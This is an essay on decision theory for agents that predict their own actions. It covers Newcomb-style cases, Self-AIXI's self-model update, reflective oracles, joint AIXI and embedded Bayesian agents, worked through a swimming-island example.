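Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which evidential and causal evaluation disagree. An opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing, and a transparent box contains a thousand dollars. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an evidential agent expects 990,000 dollars from taking one box and 11,000 from taking both. A causal agent reasons that the contents are already fixed,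 so taking both boxes gives it a thousand dollars more whether or not the opaque box is empty. With these amounts, the two evaluations disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

Everitt and colleagues balance this with a case that favours the causal rule. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. An agent can pet a kitten, which it would enjoy. An evidential agent refuses because petting the kitten would be a sign that it has the parasite. But refusing does not protect it from the parasite, so it gives up the pleasure and gains nothing.

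The two evidential rules disagree when the agent can also pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent knows from the start that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. It takes this as a sign that it is healthy, so it does not pay the doctor. An action-evidential agent does not draw this conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it pays. Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent usually could not make rain seem less likely by planning to do something very out of character if it rained, because once it was raining the agent would no longer want to carry out the plan.

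All three kinds of agent may try to manage their own later choices. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that charges it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. It knows it would otherwise take both boxes, and the contract makes taking one box the better choice. An evidential agent has no use for the contract because it would take one box anyway. In another version, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent refuses to look because it knows it would take both boxes once it had seen the contents. A causal agent is indifferent to looking. Signing the contract and refusing to look are both forms of the precommitment that Strotz described, although these agents' preferences do not change over time.

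Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by how much utility each brings. They conclude that neither approach is the final answer, because evidential agents do worse with the kitten and causal agents do worse with the boxes.

### The missing update in Self-AIXI

In Self-AIXI, the agent's unknown policy takes the place of the hidden state. Catt and colleagues give this formula for the value of an action, as equation (3) of their paper:

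Q^ζ_ξ(h,a) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Q^π_ν(h,a)

The weights ω(π | h) are those the agent had before it considered action a. The agent therefore assumes that it is equally likely to have a given policy whichever action it takes, as it would under the causal rule. To count the action as evidence, it would have to use the updated weights instead:

ω(π | h,a) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

Cole Wyeth and three co-authors point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that equation (3) leaves out this update. They think the omission was probably unintentional, because it conflicts with the rest of the Self-AIXI paper. Equation (3) would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal reasoner, while the update makes it an evidential one. In his essay, Wyeth also concludes that Catt and colleagues seem to have intended the update, and he includes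 it. Kim and Lee include it too, defining the value of an action as the expected reward conditional on both the history and the action.

The conflict appears as soon as the agent looks two steps ahead. Under the definition of ζ, the probability of the agent's next action depends on the whole history, including the action it has just taken. So an agent that simulates taking action a and then following ζ will update the policy weights to account for a during the simulation. Equation (3) instead gives, in effect, the value of picking one policy at random using the old weights, taking action a whether or not that policy would have taken it, and then following that policy forever.

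Catt and colleagues say that equation (3) follows from two similar formulas, one for averaging over environments and one for averaging over policies. The formula for environments is correct, because an action alone gives Self-AIXI no evidence about which environment it is in. But an action is evidence about the agent's policy, so the formula for policies is wrong.

The update fails if ζ(a | h) is zero, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised for evidential agents. Everitt and colleagues avoid it by requiring the agent's model to give every action nonzero probability. Kim and Lee have Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability τ, so its true policy takes each of the |A| possible actions with probability at least τ/|A|.

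### Sink or swim with a self-model

The island story shows how much the update can matter. As before, staying on the shore is worth 0.5, swimming across is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. We ignore the delay between jumping and swimming. Suppose that the agent's self-model contains two policies. The swimmer, with a weight of 0.4, jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims across. The sinker, with a weight of 0.6, jumps with probability 0.1 and then drowns.

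Without the update, the agent expects to swim with probability 0.4 if it jumps. Jumping is then worth 0.4, and the agent stays. With the update, it first works out how likely it is to jump at all:

ζ(jump) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

Swimmers account for 0.36 of the total 0.42, so jumping is worth 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and the agent jumps. With these jumping rates, an agent that uses the update jumps whenever it gives the swimmer a weight above 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an agent that doesn't.

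Everitt and colleagues' rules would not produce either of these values. Their agents choose their later actions as part of a plan, so if nothing prevents the agent from swimming, all three rules recommend jumping and then swimming. Wyeth therefore distinguishes their action-evidential rule from a version for one-step planners, which he finds more natural for an agent that is uncertain about its own later actions. The value of jumping depends on both choices:

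| | Agent chooses its later actions | Agent predicts its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping does not count as evidence | 1 | 0.4 |
| Jumping counts as evidence | 1 | about 0.86 |

The example also shows why Self-AIXI needs the update to improve on its predicted behaviour. Self-AIXI predicts that a swimmer gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average, and a sinker gets 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The predicted behaviour is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.65. Without the update, the best action is worth only 0.5, so the agent seems to do worse by choosing than by behaving as predicted. With the update, the best action is worth 0.86, and the inequality holds.

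If Self-AIXI remains in control of its actions in the water, it will swim, because swimming is then worth 1 and sinking 0, whatever the self-model predicts. The sinker hypothesis is then false, and the agent should jump. The choice between the rules is harder if the agent may really be a sinker, perhaps because it panics in deep water and can no longer choose what to do.

### Whether the agent should count its jump as evidence

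The argument for the update is that jumping is evidence about whether the agent will swim. The agent cannot inspect its own policy, but it estimates that swimmers are nine times as likely to jump as sinkers are. After jumping, it would put its chance of swimming at 0.86, even if it had used equation (3) on the shore. It can foresee this before it jumps, so an agent that uses 0.4 is valuing the jump with a probability that it knows it would abandon as soon as it jumped.

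*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends evidential reasoning more generally, for agents that are part of the world they predict. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one copy cooperates, this is strong evidence that the other will too, so an evidential agent cooperates. An agent's later self is arguably a kind of copy too, though the comparison is weaker for the island because the two programs face the same decision, while the agent faces different decisions on the shore and in the water. Jumping is evidence of swimming only if the two tend to go together in the policies that the agent might have. Self-AIXI uses this kind of evidence more narrowly. With the update, it treats its action as evidence about its own policy but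 not about anyone else's, because it keeps its two mixtures separate.

The case against the update is that jumping does not turn a sinker into a swimmer. The jump may be good news about the agent's character, but it only reveals a character the agent already had. A causal reasoner can therefore accept that it will be more confident in the water without counting this as a benefit of jumping. The update can also deter an agent from a good action. Suppose swimmers are cautious and jump with probability 0.1, sinkers are reckless and jump with probability 0.9, and the agent gives itself a 0.6 chance of being a swimmer. A causal agent jumps, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. An evidential agent takes the jump as a sign of recklessness, puts its chance of swimming at 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14, and stays, which is the same mistake the agent with the kitten makes.

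A hundred agents to whom the original self-model applies would include forty swimmers and sixty sinkers. If they jump at the predicted rates, 36 swimmers and 6 sinkers jump, the other 58 agents stay, and the average reward across all hundred is 0.65. If all hundred follow the evidential rule, they all jump, sixty of them drown, and the average falls to 0.4. If they all follow the causal rule, they all stay and get 0.5. The evidential agents go wrong because they rely on jumping rates that no longer apply to them. Swimmers and sinkers now reason in the same way and reach the same decision, so the decision does not show which kind an agent is.

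A defender of the update can reply that the self-model is wrong. An agent that knows it will follow the same rule whether it is a swimmer or a sinker should think it is equally likely to jump in either case. Updating on the jump then leaves its chance of swimming at 0.4, so it stays, as a causal agent would.

The two rules can also agree if the agent notices an inclination to jump before it decides. Suppose swimmers feel this inclination nine times in ten and sinkers once in ten. An agent that feels the inclination has a 0.86 chance of being a swimmer, and one that does not has a chance of about 0.07. Causal and evidential agents can both use this information, because they already have it when they choose. Those who feel the inclination jump and the others stay, which brings the average reward back to 0.65. Once an agent has taken its inclination into account, jumping gives it no further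 evidence about whether it is a swimmer.

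## Beliefs about oneself that one's own choices do not refute

Self-AIXI is a one-step planner that predicts its later actions with a self-model, the mixture ζ. It can learn to predict them well only if ζ covers its own policy π_S. But π_S is defined as the policy that looks best given ζ, so changing ζ can change the policy that ζ has to cover.

### Adding the missing policy

One remedy is to work out π_S for some self-model and add it to the list of policies, but this can fail. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues explain why, using two agents that predict each other. When one agent adds the other's policy to its list, its own best policy may change, and the other agent's list may not contain the new one. A single agent can have the same problem with its self-model.

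In the island story, staying is worth 0.5, swimming across 1 and drowning 0. Suppose the agent is clumsy on the shore and does the opposite of what it intends one time in ten. Its self-model starts with a single policy, under which it intends to stay and would sink if it entered the water. Jumping then looks worthless, so the agent intends to stay. But if it slipped in, it would swim, because swimming is worth more than sinking. Its self-model therefore does not include its actual policy, which is to stay and, if in the water, to swim.

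Now add that policy with a weight of 0.6. Under both policies the agent ends up in the water one time in ten, so jumping is not evidence for one over the other. Jumping is now worth 0.6, so the agent intends to jump. Its policy is now to jump and swim, which is not on the list either. Adding this third policy makes jumping look at least as good as before, so the agent's choice stays the same, and the list now contains the policy that results from that choice.

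The process ends here because the story has only four policies. When histories can grow without limit, it may never end. A list with just one suitable policy may satisfy the condition, but it leaves the agent nothing to learn about itself. The set of all policies is too large, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every member a positive weight. The agent needs a set that is varied enough to leave it something to learn, small enough to list, and closed, meaning that planning with the set always produces a policy in the set.

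### Why a computable self-model leaves something out

The set of all computable policies looks like a natural candidate. A short diagonal argument shows that no computable self-model can cover it.

Suppose P is a computable predictor that takes any history and returns the probabilities that the next action will be left or right. A programmer can write a contrarian program that runs P on its own history and takes whichever action has the lower probability, going left if the probabilities are equal. The contrarian is computable because P is. At every step P gives the contrarian's action a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the sequence of the first n actions a probability of at most 2^−n.

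If P were a Bayesian mixture that included the contrarian with a weight of 1/1000, it would have to give the contrarian's sequence of actions a probability of at least 1/1000, however long the sequence, because the contrarian hypothesis predicts every action with certainty. But P gives the first ten actions a probability of at most 2^−10, or 1/1024, which is too low. Any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction after enough steps. P therefore leaves out the contrarian, and since P could be any computable mixture, every computable mixture leaves out some computable policy.

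Like the contrarian, Self-AIXI consults its self-model before acting, though it does not try to defy it. If ζ is computable, π_S may be one of the policies that ζ leaves out. If ζ covers every computable policy, ζ is not computable, and a policy that depends on it need not be computable either. AIXI has a related problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its list of hypotheses, so it cannot treat another AIXI as part of its environment.

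A more powerful predictor does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a device could answer every question about ordinary programs. The contrarian argument would still apply to the larger class of programs that can use the device. Predicting those programs would take a second device, and predicting programs that use the second would take a third.

### The grain of truth condition

For self-prediction, the grain of truth condition requires a constant c > 0 such that

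ζ(a₁…aₙ | e₁…eₙ₋₁) ≥ c · π_S(a₁…aₙ | e₁…eₙ₋₁)

for all sequences of actions and percepts of any length. If ζ is a Bayesian mixture that includes π_S, the weight of π_S can serve as c.

The constant c limits how often the agent can be wrong about itself. Suppose that π_S never randomises, and count an error of −ln ζ(a | h) whenever the agent takes action a after history h. The errors then add up to at most ln(1/c) over the agent's life. With c = 1/1000, the total is at most 6.9. Each time the agent takes an action to which the self-model assigned probability 1/2, the total grows by 0.69, so this can happen at most nine times.

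This condition is harder to meet than the corresponding condition for environments, because Self-AIXI's prior beliefs about itself partly determine how it acts, whereas an astronomer's prior beliefs about the planets do not affect their orbits. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing the prior or the planning method changes the true policy, and therefore what the prior has to cover.

### Reflective oracles

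Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid the contrarian argument in 2015. Their reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers yes-or-no questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program T, given an input x, outputs α with a probability greater than a given fraction p.

For each program and input, the oracle's answers have to fit a set of probabilities q_α that add up to 1:

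- If p < q_α, the answer is yes.
- If p > q_α, the answer is no.
- If p = q_α, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of saying yes.

If T always produces an output, q_α is the true probability that the output is α. If T might run for ever without producing one, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

Suppose the contrarian now asks the oracle whether the contrarian will go left with probability greater than 1/2. It can ask about itself because a standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's lets a program refer to its own code. The contrarian goes right if the answer is yes and left if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes with probability r, the contrarian therefore goes left with probability 1 − r.

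If 1 − r were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to say yes every time, so r would be 1 and the contrarian would never go left. If 1 − r were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to say no every time, and the contrarian would always go left. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. The probability of going left then equals the threshold in the question, where the oracle may randomise. The contrarian goes left half the time, and a prediction of 1/2 is correct. If the contrarian asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to say yes with probability 0.7, and the contrarian would go left with probability 0.3.

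The contrarian cannot refute the oracle by asking it more questions. It can estimate its own probability of going left by repeated halving, and ten questions narrow the answer to an interval of width 1/1024. But no finite number of questions gives the exact value, and at that value the oracle's answers are random. Self-prediction is therefore possible because the answers leave out a small amount of information. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once, although their proof does not provide a way to construct it.

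### A self-model that contains Self-AIXI

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor use such an oracle to build the self-model that Self-AIXI needs. Their class contains every policy that a randomised program with access to the oracle O can carry out. This removes the circularity because O determines the class before anyone chooses ζ.

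The first step is to construct a mixture ζ that belongs to the class and satisfies the grain of truth condition for every policy in it. Weights based on program length usually add up to less than 1, so ζ would be missing some probability. A program that consults the oracle about its own completed probabilities solves this problem. No such construction is possible for computable policies, as the contrarian shows.

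It remains to show that π_S is in the class as well. With the oracle, a program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but it can't simply pick the largest. If two actions have exactly the same value, better and better estimates will never settle which is larger, and the program will run for ever. For two actions a and b, the program instead consults the oracle about an auxiliary program that outputs a with probability

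½ · [1 + Q(a) − Q(b)]

and chooses a if the oracle says that this exceeds 1/2. If jumping is worth 0.86 and staying 0.5, the probability is 0.68 and the agent jumps. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is equally good. The whole procedure is a randomised program with access to O, so π_S belongs to the class that ζ covers.

Theorem 30 of the paper states this result for an environment mixture ξ whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate to any chosen precision. The paper describes the result as somewhat unsatisfying because no program can list all environments of that kind, so ξ cannot be a mixture of them all. Theorem 31 removes the restriction by letting environments use the oracle too. The oracle must then distinguish actions from percepts, so that it completes a policy with actions and an environment with percepts.

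Catt and colleagues assumed that the self-model covers π_S but gave no example where this holds. The two theorems provide one, using the version of Self-AIXI that treats its present action as evidence about its policy. They do not show that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI. Catt and colleagues' argument for that also needs an assumption about actions the agent never takes, and Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor leave that assumption aside.

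### What "computable in the limit" promises

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. This means that a program can produce a series of estimates for each question that converges to the correct value. Self-AIXI's policy is then computable in the limit too.

The definition does not require the program to indicate how close its current guess is to the right answer. For example, to answer whether another program will ever stop, one can guess no at first and change to yes if that program stops. The final guess is always right, but someone who sees a no can never be sure that it is final. Ordinary numerical calculation gives a stronger guarantee, since a person who wants π to a hundred digits knows when they have them.

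There is also a contrarian for every finite amount of calculation. If an agent stops after a million steps and uses the estimate it has, that estimate comes from an ordinary program, so a contrarian can run the same million steps and do the opposite of what the estimate predicts. Longer calculation will correct the mistake about this contrarian, but another contrarian can run the longer calculation too. Convergence in the limit therefore doesn't give a practical agent a self-model that is right about every program it might be.

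It is still an advance on what anyone has shown for AIXI. According to Meulemans and colleagues, AIXI itself is not computable in the limit, but a version that only comes within a fixed margin of the best value is. Wyeth and Hutter think the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is a more promising basis for approximation, because one can stop the calculation at any time and use the current result. They also call the model's unlimited computing power a serious limitation and say it is unclear how the model would treat a self-improving agent.

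Not every reflective oracle is computable in the limit. The conditions do not fully determine how an oracle randomises or how it completes programs that never produce an output, and these choices can encode almost anything.

### Whether an agent and its world can share an oracle

This freedom leads to the main objection. Two agents with different reflective oracles may complete the same program differently, and each agent's policy may fall outside the class that the other considers. Results about several agents predicting one another therefore require them all to use the same oracle. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. Separate agents would ordinarily have no reason to resolve every tie and every endless calculation in the same way.

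They reply that the assumption is more reasonable for self-prediction. Only one agent needs the oracle, and it can use the same one to model both itself and its environment. If an ordinary program can calculate the probability of every history to any chosen precision, those probabilities belong to the class whichever oracle the agent uses. Self-AIXI could therefore learn about a computable world even if nothing else in that world has access to its oracle.

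The reply answers the objection as long as the environment contains no other agent with a different oracle. If there is one, the agent may still predict itself correctly from its beliefs, but those beliefs may leave out the true environment. Wyeth and his co-authors suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture, or parts of one mind, might share something like an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative to reflective oracles called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about worlds whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that it exists, but like a reflective oracle, it is an idealisation.

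### One belief about self and world

An agent could use a single mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, instead of keeping separate beliefs about itself and its environment as Self-AIXI does. The simplest way to do this is to apply the universal prior to that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It still plans like AIXI, but its past actions now affect its beliefs about the world.

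Joint AIXI can fail to learn because each hypothesis in its mixture predicts both actions and percepts, and gains or loses weight on both. A hypothesis that describes the environment perfectly can lose weight because it predicts the agent's actions badly. There may be no hypothesis in the mixture that predicts the actions well, since joint AIXI is too hard to compute to be in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

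Their negative result concerns a simple environment in which each percept copies the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, the joint mixture never converges to this rule. Its probability for the correct next percept keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole series of percepts tends to zero. AIXI's usual mixture treats actions only as inputs, and always gives the series at least the prior weight of the copying rule. The harmful sequence of actions must be incomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce it.

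The universal prior reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. Normalisation removes this possibility and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the prior gives the correct next percept 0.6, a wrong one 0.1 and stopping 0.3, normalisation raises the correct percept's probability to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this correction, the joint mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment that its hypotheses cover, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open question, and they think it unlikely.

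Another repair is to score each hypothesis only on how well it predicted percepts, not actions. The resulting mixture never does worse than AIXI's usual one by more than a constant factor, but the agent's actions no longer count as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

With a reflective oracle, the problem disappears because the agent's policy belongs to the class of hypotheses. Wyeth also observes that the choice between joint and separate beliefs then matters less than one might expect. Let ρ be the joint mixture, and let ξζ be the combination of separate mixtures for environment and self. Some program with an oracle produces actions according to ζ and percepts according to ξ, so ρ includes ξζ with some positive weight. Conversely, the action probabilities of ρ define a policy that ζ includes, and its percept probabilities define an environment that ξ includes. There are therefore positive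 constants c and d such that

ρ ≥ c · ξζ and ξζ ≥ d · ρ

for every history. The second inequality needs the oracle, because without it the separate parts of ρ may be too hard to compute to belong to either class.

As a result, an agent that starts with separate beliefs can learn that its actions and its environment are connected, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that they are not. But the constants may be very small. With a factor of 1,000, one mixture could assign a probability of 0.9 to the agent swimming and the other 0.01, which would lead to opposite decisions on the shore. The two kinds of belief lead to similar predictions in the long run, but they can still lead to different actions while the agent has little experience.

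### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues extend the joint approach. In their work, a "universe" is a rule that gives the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts. An embedded Bayesian agent has a mixture ρ over universes and updates their weights after every action and every percept.

Such an agent can have coupled beliefs, in which learning about itself also tells it about its environment. Suppose that designers usually send bold agents to calm seas and timid agents to rough ones. An agent that doesn't know its own type or the state of the sea might have this prior:

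| | Calm sea | Rough sea |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, jumps nine times in ten | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Timid, jumps one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before acting, it gives a calm sea a probability of 0.5. If it jumps, the probability becomes

(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.74

because the overall chance of jumping is 0.5. With separate beliefs, all four entries would be 0.25, and jumping would leave the probability of a calm sea at 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling of a particular policy π and environment ν by

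log [ w(π,ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

which is positive for bold agents in calm seas and negative for bold agents in rough ones. If it is zero for every pair, the one-step planner with joint beliefs acts in the same way as one with separate beliefs.

Coupled beliefs can improve prediction. Averaged over the universes in the agent's own prior, the joint mixture never predicts worse than the separate mixtures derived from it, though it may learn more slowly in some universes, such as one where the agent is bold and the sea is rough. The objection to evidential evaluation now also applies to beliefs about the weather, because the agent treats jumping as evidence of a calm sea even though jumping does not calm it. Meulemans and colleagues favour this kind of reasoning because it allows similar agents to cooperate and because current AI models learn this sort of conditional probability.

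Their one-step planner uses ρ to predict its later actions. They also define planners that choose the next k actions and predict the rest. The value of an action is then

Q^k(h,a) = Σ_e ρ(e | h,a) · [ (1 − γ)r + γ max_a′ Q^(k−1)(hae,a′) ]

where Q¹ is the value that the one-step planner uses.

Suppose the agent needs two strokes to cross the water and expects to make each with probability 0.6. If neither the jump nor the first stroke is evidence about what it will do next, and we ignore delays, a one-step planner values jumping at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and stays. A two-step planner treats the first stroke as a choice it can make now, so it values jumping at 0.6 and jumps. A three-step planner values jumping at 1 and would jump even if it had no confidence in either stroke. Looking further ahead reduces the harm from unjustified self-doubt, but it also leaves less room for justified doubt. If the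 agent might freeze after jumping, the three-step planner cannot take this into account as a fact about its own later choices.

### When beliefs and choices support each other

The grain of truth condition does not guarantee good choices, because the agent may stay wrong about actions it never takes. Suppose the agent on the island is no longer clumsy and its self-model contains two policies. Under the first, with weight 0.99, it always stays on the shore but would swim if it were in the water. Under the second, with weight 0.01, it jumps one time in ten and drowns.

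A one-step planner that treats its jump as evidence works out which policy it would have if it jumped. The first policy never jumps, so jumping would rule it out and leave only the second. The agent therefore values jumping at 0 and stays, although it would choose to swim if it were in the water. Its actual policy is the first one, to which it gave a weight of 0.99, yet it is certain that it would drown if it jumped. More time on the shore would raise that weight without changing its belief about drowning. If the agent did not treat jumping as evidence, it would value the jump at 0.99 and would jump.

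When several agents are involved, game theorists call this kind of stability a subjective Nash equilibrium. In Kalai and Lehrer's definition, each player acts optimally given its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if a player acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to embedded agents with their subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is still the best response to its own beliefs, but these may now include beliefs about itself and about how its actions are connected with those of others. The idea that actions may be connected in this way comes from Spohn's work on dependency equilibria.

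Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents playing a repeated game approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if they plan optimally and their beliefs satisfy the grain of truth condition. This does not imply that the agents get the best reward available to them. For agents with separate beliefs in repeated games, Kalai and Lehrer had shown that mistaken beliefs about untried actions do little harm, since the players behave as they would in some ordinary Nash equilibrium. That result depends on the players knowing their own payoffs and seeing all the moves. In more general environments, an agent can wrongly believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be disastrous, so it never tries one and discovers the mistake. The agent on the shore makes this mistake about its own later conduct, and receives 0.5 when it could have received 1.

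## When trusting one's later self gives the best plan

By the one-shot deviation principle, a one-step planner that correctly predicts its own policy at every history is optimal. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own behaviour only from the actions it takes, so its predictions may stay wrong about what it would do after an action it avoids. Catt and colleagues nevertheless argue that its performance approaches AIXI's. Part of their argument follows from learning alone, but the rest needs an assumption about the avoided actions.

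### What learning guarantees

Let a* be the action that Self-AIXI takes after history h. The one-step gap is the amount by which taking a* once, and then behaving as predicted, beats behaving as predicted from the start:

gap(h) = max_a Q^ζ(h,a) − V^ζ(h)

All values here use the agent's own environment mixture ξ. V^ζ(h) is an average over actions, and a* alone contributes ζ(a* | h) · Q^ζ(h,a*) to it. Since no value exceeds 1,

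gap(h) ≤ (1 − ζ(a* | h)) · Q^ζ(h,a*) ≤ 1 − ζ(a* | h)

If the self-model gave a probability of 0.99 to the action that the agent takes, the agent gains at most 0.01 by choosing it.

In the earlier example with c = 1/1000, the grain of truth condition limits the self-model's total error, the sum of −ln ζ(a* | h) over all steps, to 6.9. Because 1 − x is never more than −ln x, the one-step gaps also add up to at most 6.9, so the gap can exceed 0.1 in at most 69 steps. The argument works only if the agent counts its present action as evidence about its policy, because otherwise V^ζ is not the average of the action values.

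Catt and colleagues reach the same conclusion using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any event. Two policies' values can differ by no more than this distance, and along the agent's own history the distance between ζ and the real policy shrinks to zero. (Their proof also equates V^π_S with max_a Q^ζ. The two are equal only if the agent's later behaviour is worth what the self-model predicts, but the bound on the gap does not depend on it.)

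### The condition on avoided actions

A small one-step gap means that the agent can gain little by changing a single action. It might still gain a lot by changing several. Let the shortfall Δ be the difference between the optimal value and the value of the predicted behaviour:

Δ(h) = V*(h) − V^ζ(h)

For any given action, Q* and Q^ζ include the same immediate reward and differ only in what follows. The shortfall now is therefore limited by the gap now and the shortfall later:

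Δ(h) ≤ gap(h) + γ · max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h,a) · Δ(hae)

The maximum covers every action, including those that Self-AIXI never takes, and learning puts no limit on the shortfall after them. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that, from some time onwards,

E[ max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h,a) · Δ(hae) ] ≤ (1 + α) · E[ Δ(hae) ], where 1 + α < 1/γ

Here E is the average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The left side is the expected shortfall after the action that would leave the largest shortfall, and the right side uses the action that the agent actually takes. The condition requires that no deviation leave the agent much further below the optimum than its normal behaviour does, where "much further" means about 1 per cent when γ = 0.99. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition sensible off-policy.

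Under this assumption, a shortfall that never disappeared would have to keep growing. Suppose that the gaps are negligible, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005. Each step's expected shortfall would then be at least 1/0.99495 times the previous one, so a shortfall of 0.49 would pass 1 within 141 steps. That is impossible, because values lie between 0 and 1. More generally, if the expected gaps stay below β, the expected shortfall stays below

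β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

Learning eventually makes β as small as one likes, so the shortfall goes to zero.

### How much the theorems claim

This result averages over the environments in ξ. Catt and colleagues extend it to any single environment ν in the mixture. If ν has prior weight w(ν), the expected shortfall in ν is at most 1/w(ν) times the average shortfall, so it also goes to zero.

Both results still measure value by the agent's beliefs. To compare the rewards that Self-AIXI and AIXI would actually receive in ν, Catt and colleagues also assume that ξ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI. This is another assumption about unobserved consequences, because AIXI might take actions that Self-AIXI has never tried. Their last theorem concerns classes of environments in which some policy can learn to act optimally whichever environment it is in. Self-AIXI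 also learns to act optimally in these classes if its predicted behaviour is already nearly as good as that of such policies after every history. They had not found an interesting case in which this condition holds.

Matching AIXI would not make the agent optimal in the real environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recalls the "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI strongly believes that it will receive zero reward for ever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI may then never depart from that policy, and so never discover that the belief is false. Self-AIXI can hold this kind of belief about its environment and, unlike AIXI, about itself as well.

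### Distrust that confirms itself

A one-step planner on the island stayed on the shore when its self-model gave a weight of only 0.01 to a policy that jumps and drowns. Any smaller doubt has the same effect. With the same payoffs and a single chance to jump, let the self-model give weight 1 − δ to the policy "stay, but swim if in the water" and weight δ to "jump, then sink". Only the second policy jumps, so

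ζ(jump) = (1 − δ) · 0 + δ · 1 = δ

P(swim | jump) = (1 − δ) · 0 / δ = 0

Jumping therefore looks worthless to the agent, so it stays, although it would swim if it were in the water. It gave its real policy weight 1 − δ.

This works for every δ above 0. Even when δ is one in a million, so that the agent is almost certain of its real policy, it still assigns jumping a value of 0. At δ = 0 the formula would divide zero by zero, and the self-model would need another way to predict what happens after a jump.

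The opposite belief can also confirm itself. If the agent gives weight 1 − δ to "jump, then swim" and δ to "jump, then sink", jumping is no longer evidence that it will sink. Jumping is worth 1 − δ, so the agent jumps whenever δ is below 0.5, and then swims. The same agent may therefore stay on the island for good or cross at once, depending on its prior beliefs about itself.

A richer self-model does not remove the problem. Suppose 999/1,000 of the doubt δ goes to "jump, then sink" and the remaining 1/1,000 goes to a mixture of all the other policies. Even if every policy in that mixture jumped and swam, the probability of swimming after a jump would be only 0.001.

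### Does the condition assume the conclusion?

Wyeth calls the condition "reasonable off-policy" and objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". On his reading, the condition assumes the agent already knows that it will swim if it jumps, although it has never jumped. The theorem concerns the long run, so we can check this objection only in a version of the story that lasts for ever.

Each day on the shore now brings a reward of 0.5 and another chance to jump. The agent receives nothing on the day it jumps. From the next day on, it receives 1 a day if it swims and 0 if it sinks. With γ = 0.99, jumping and swimming is worth 0.99, and staying on the shore forever is worth 0.5.

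The self-model assigns probability 0.99 to the policy "always stay, but swim if in the water". It divides the other 0.01 among policies that stay until a certain day, then jump and sink, with 0.01/2 for day 1, 0.01/4 for day 2 and so on. Each day that the agent stays rules out one of these policies and halves their total probability, which is about one in 100,000 after ten days. But on any given day, the only policy that would jump is one that would sink, so the agent values jumping at 0 every day and always stays.

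The self-model learns the real policy almost perfectly here, and the one-step gap goes to zero, but the shortfall on the shore stays at about 0.49. In the water the optimal value is 1 and the predicted value is 0, so the shortfall is 1. This is about twice the shortfall after staying, but the condition allows a difference of only 1 per cent.

To see what it would take to meet the condition, let p be the probability of swimming that the agent predicts after a jump. The shortfall in the water is then 1 − p, and on the shore it is γ − 0.5. The condition requires

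1 − p < (γ − 0.5)/γ, or p > 0.5/γ

But jumping is worth γp, so the agent would jump exactly when its self-trust exceeds 0.5/γ. Wyeth's objection is correct in this story, because the condition rules out a staying agent only by requiring enough confidence to make it jump.

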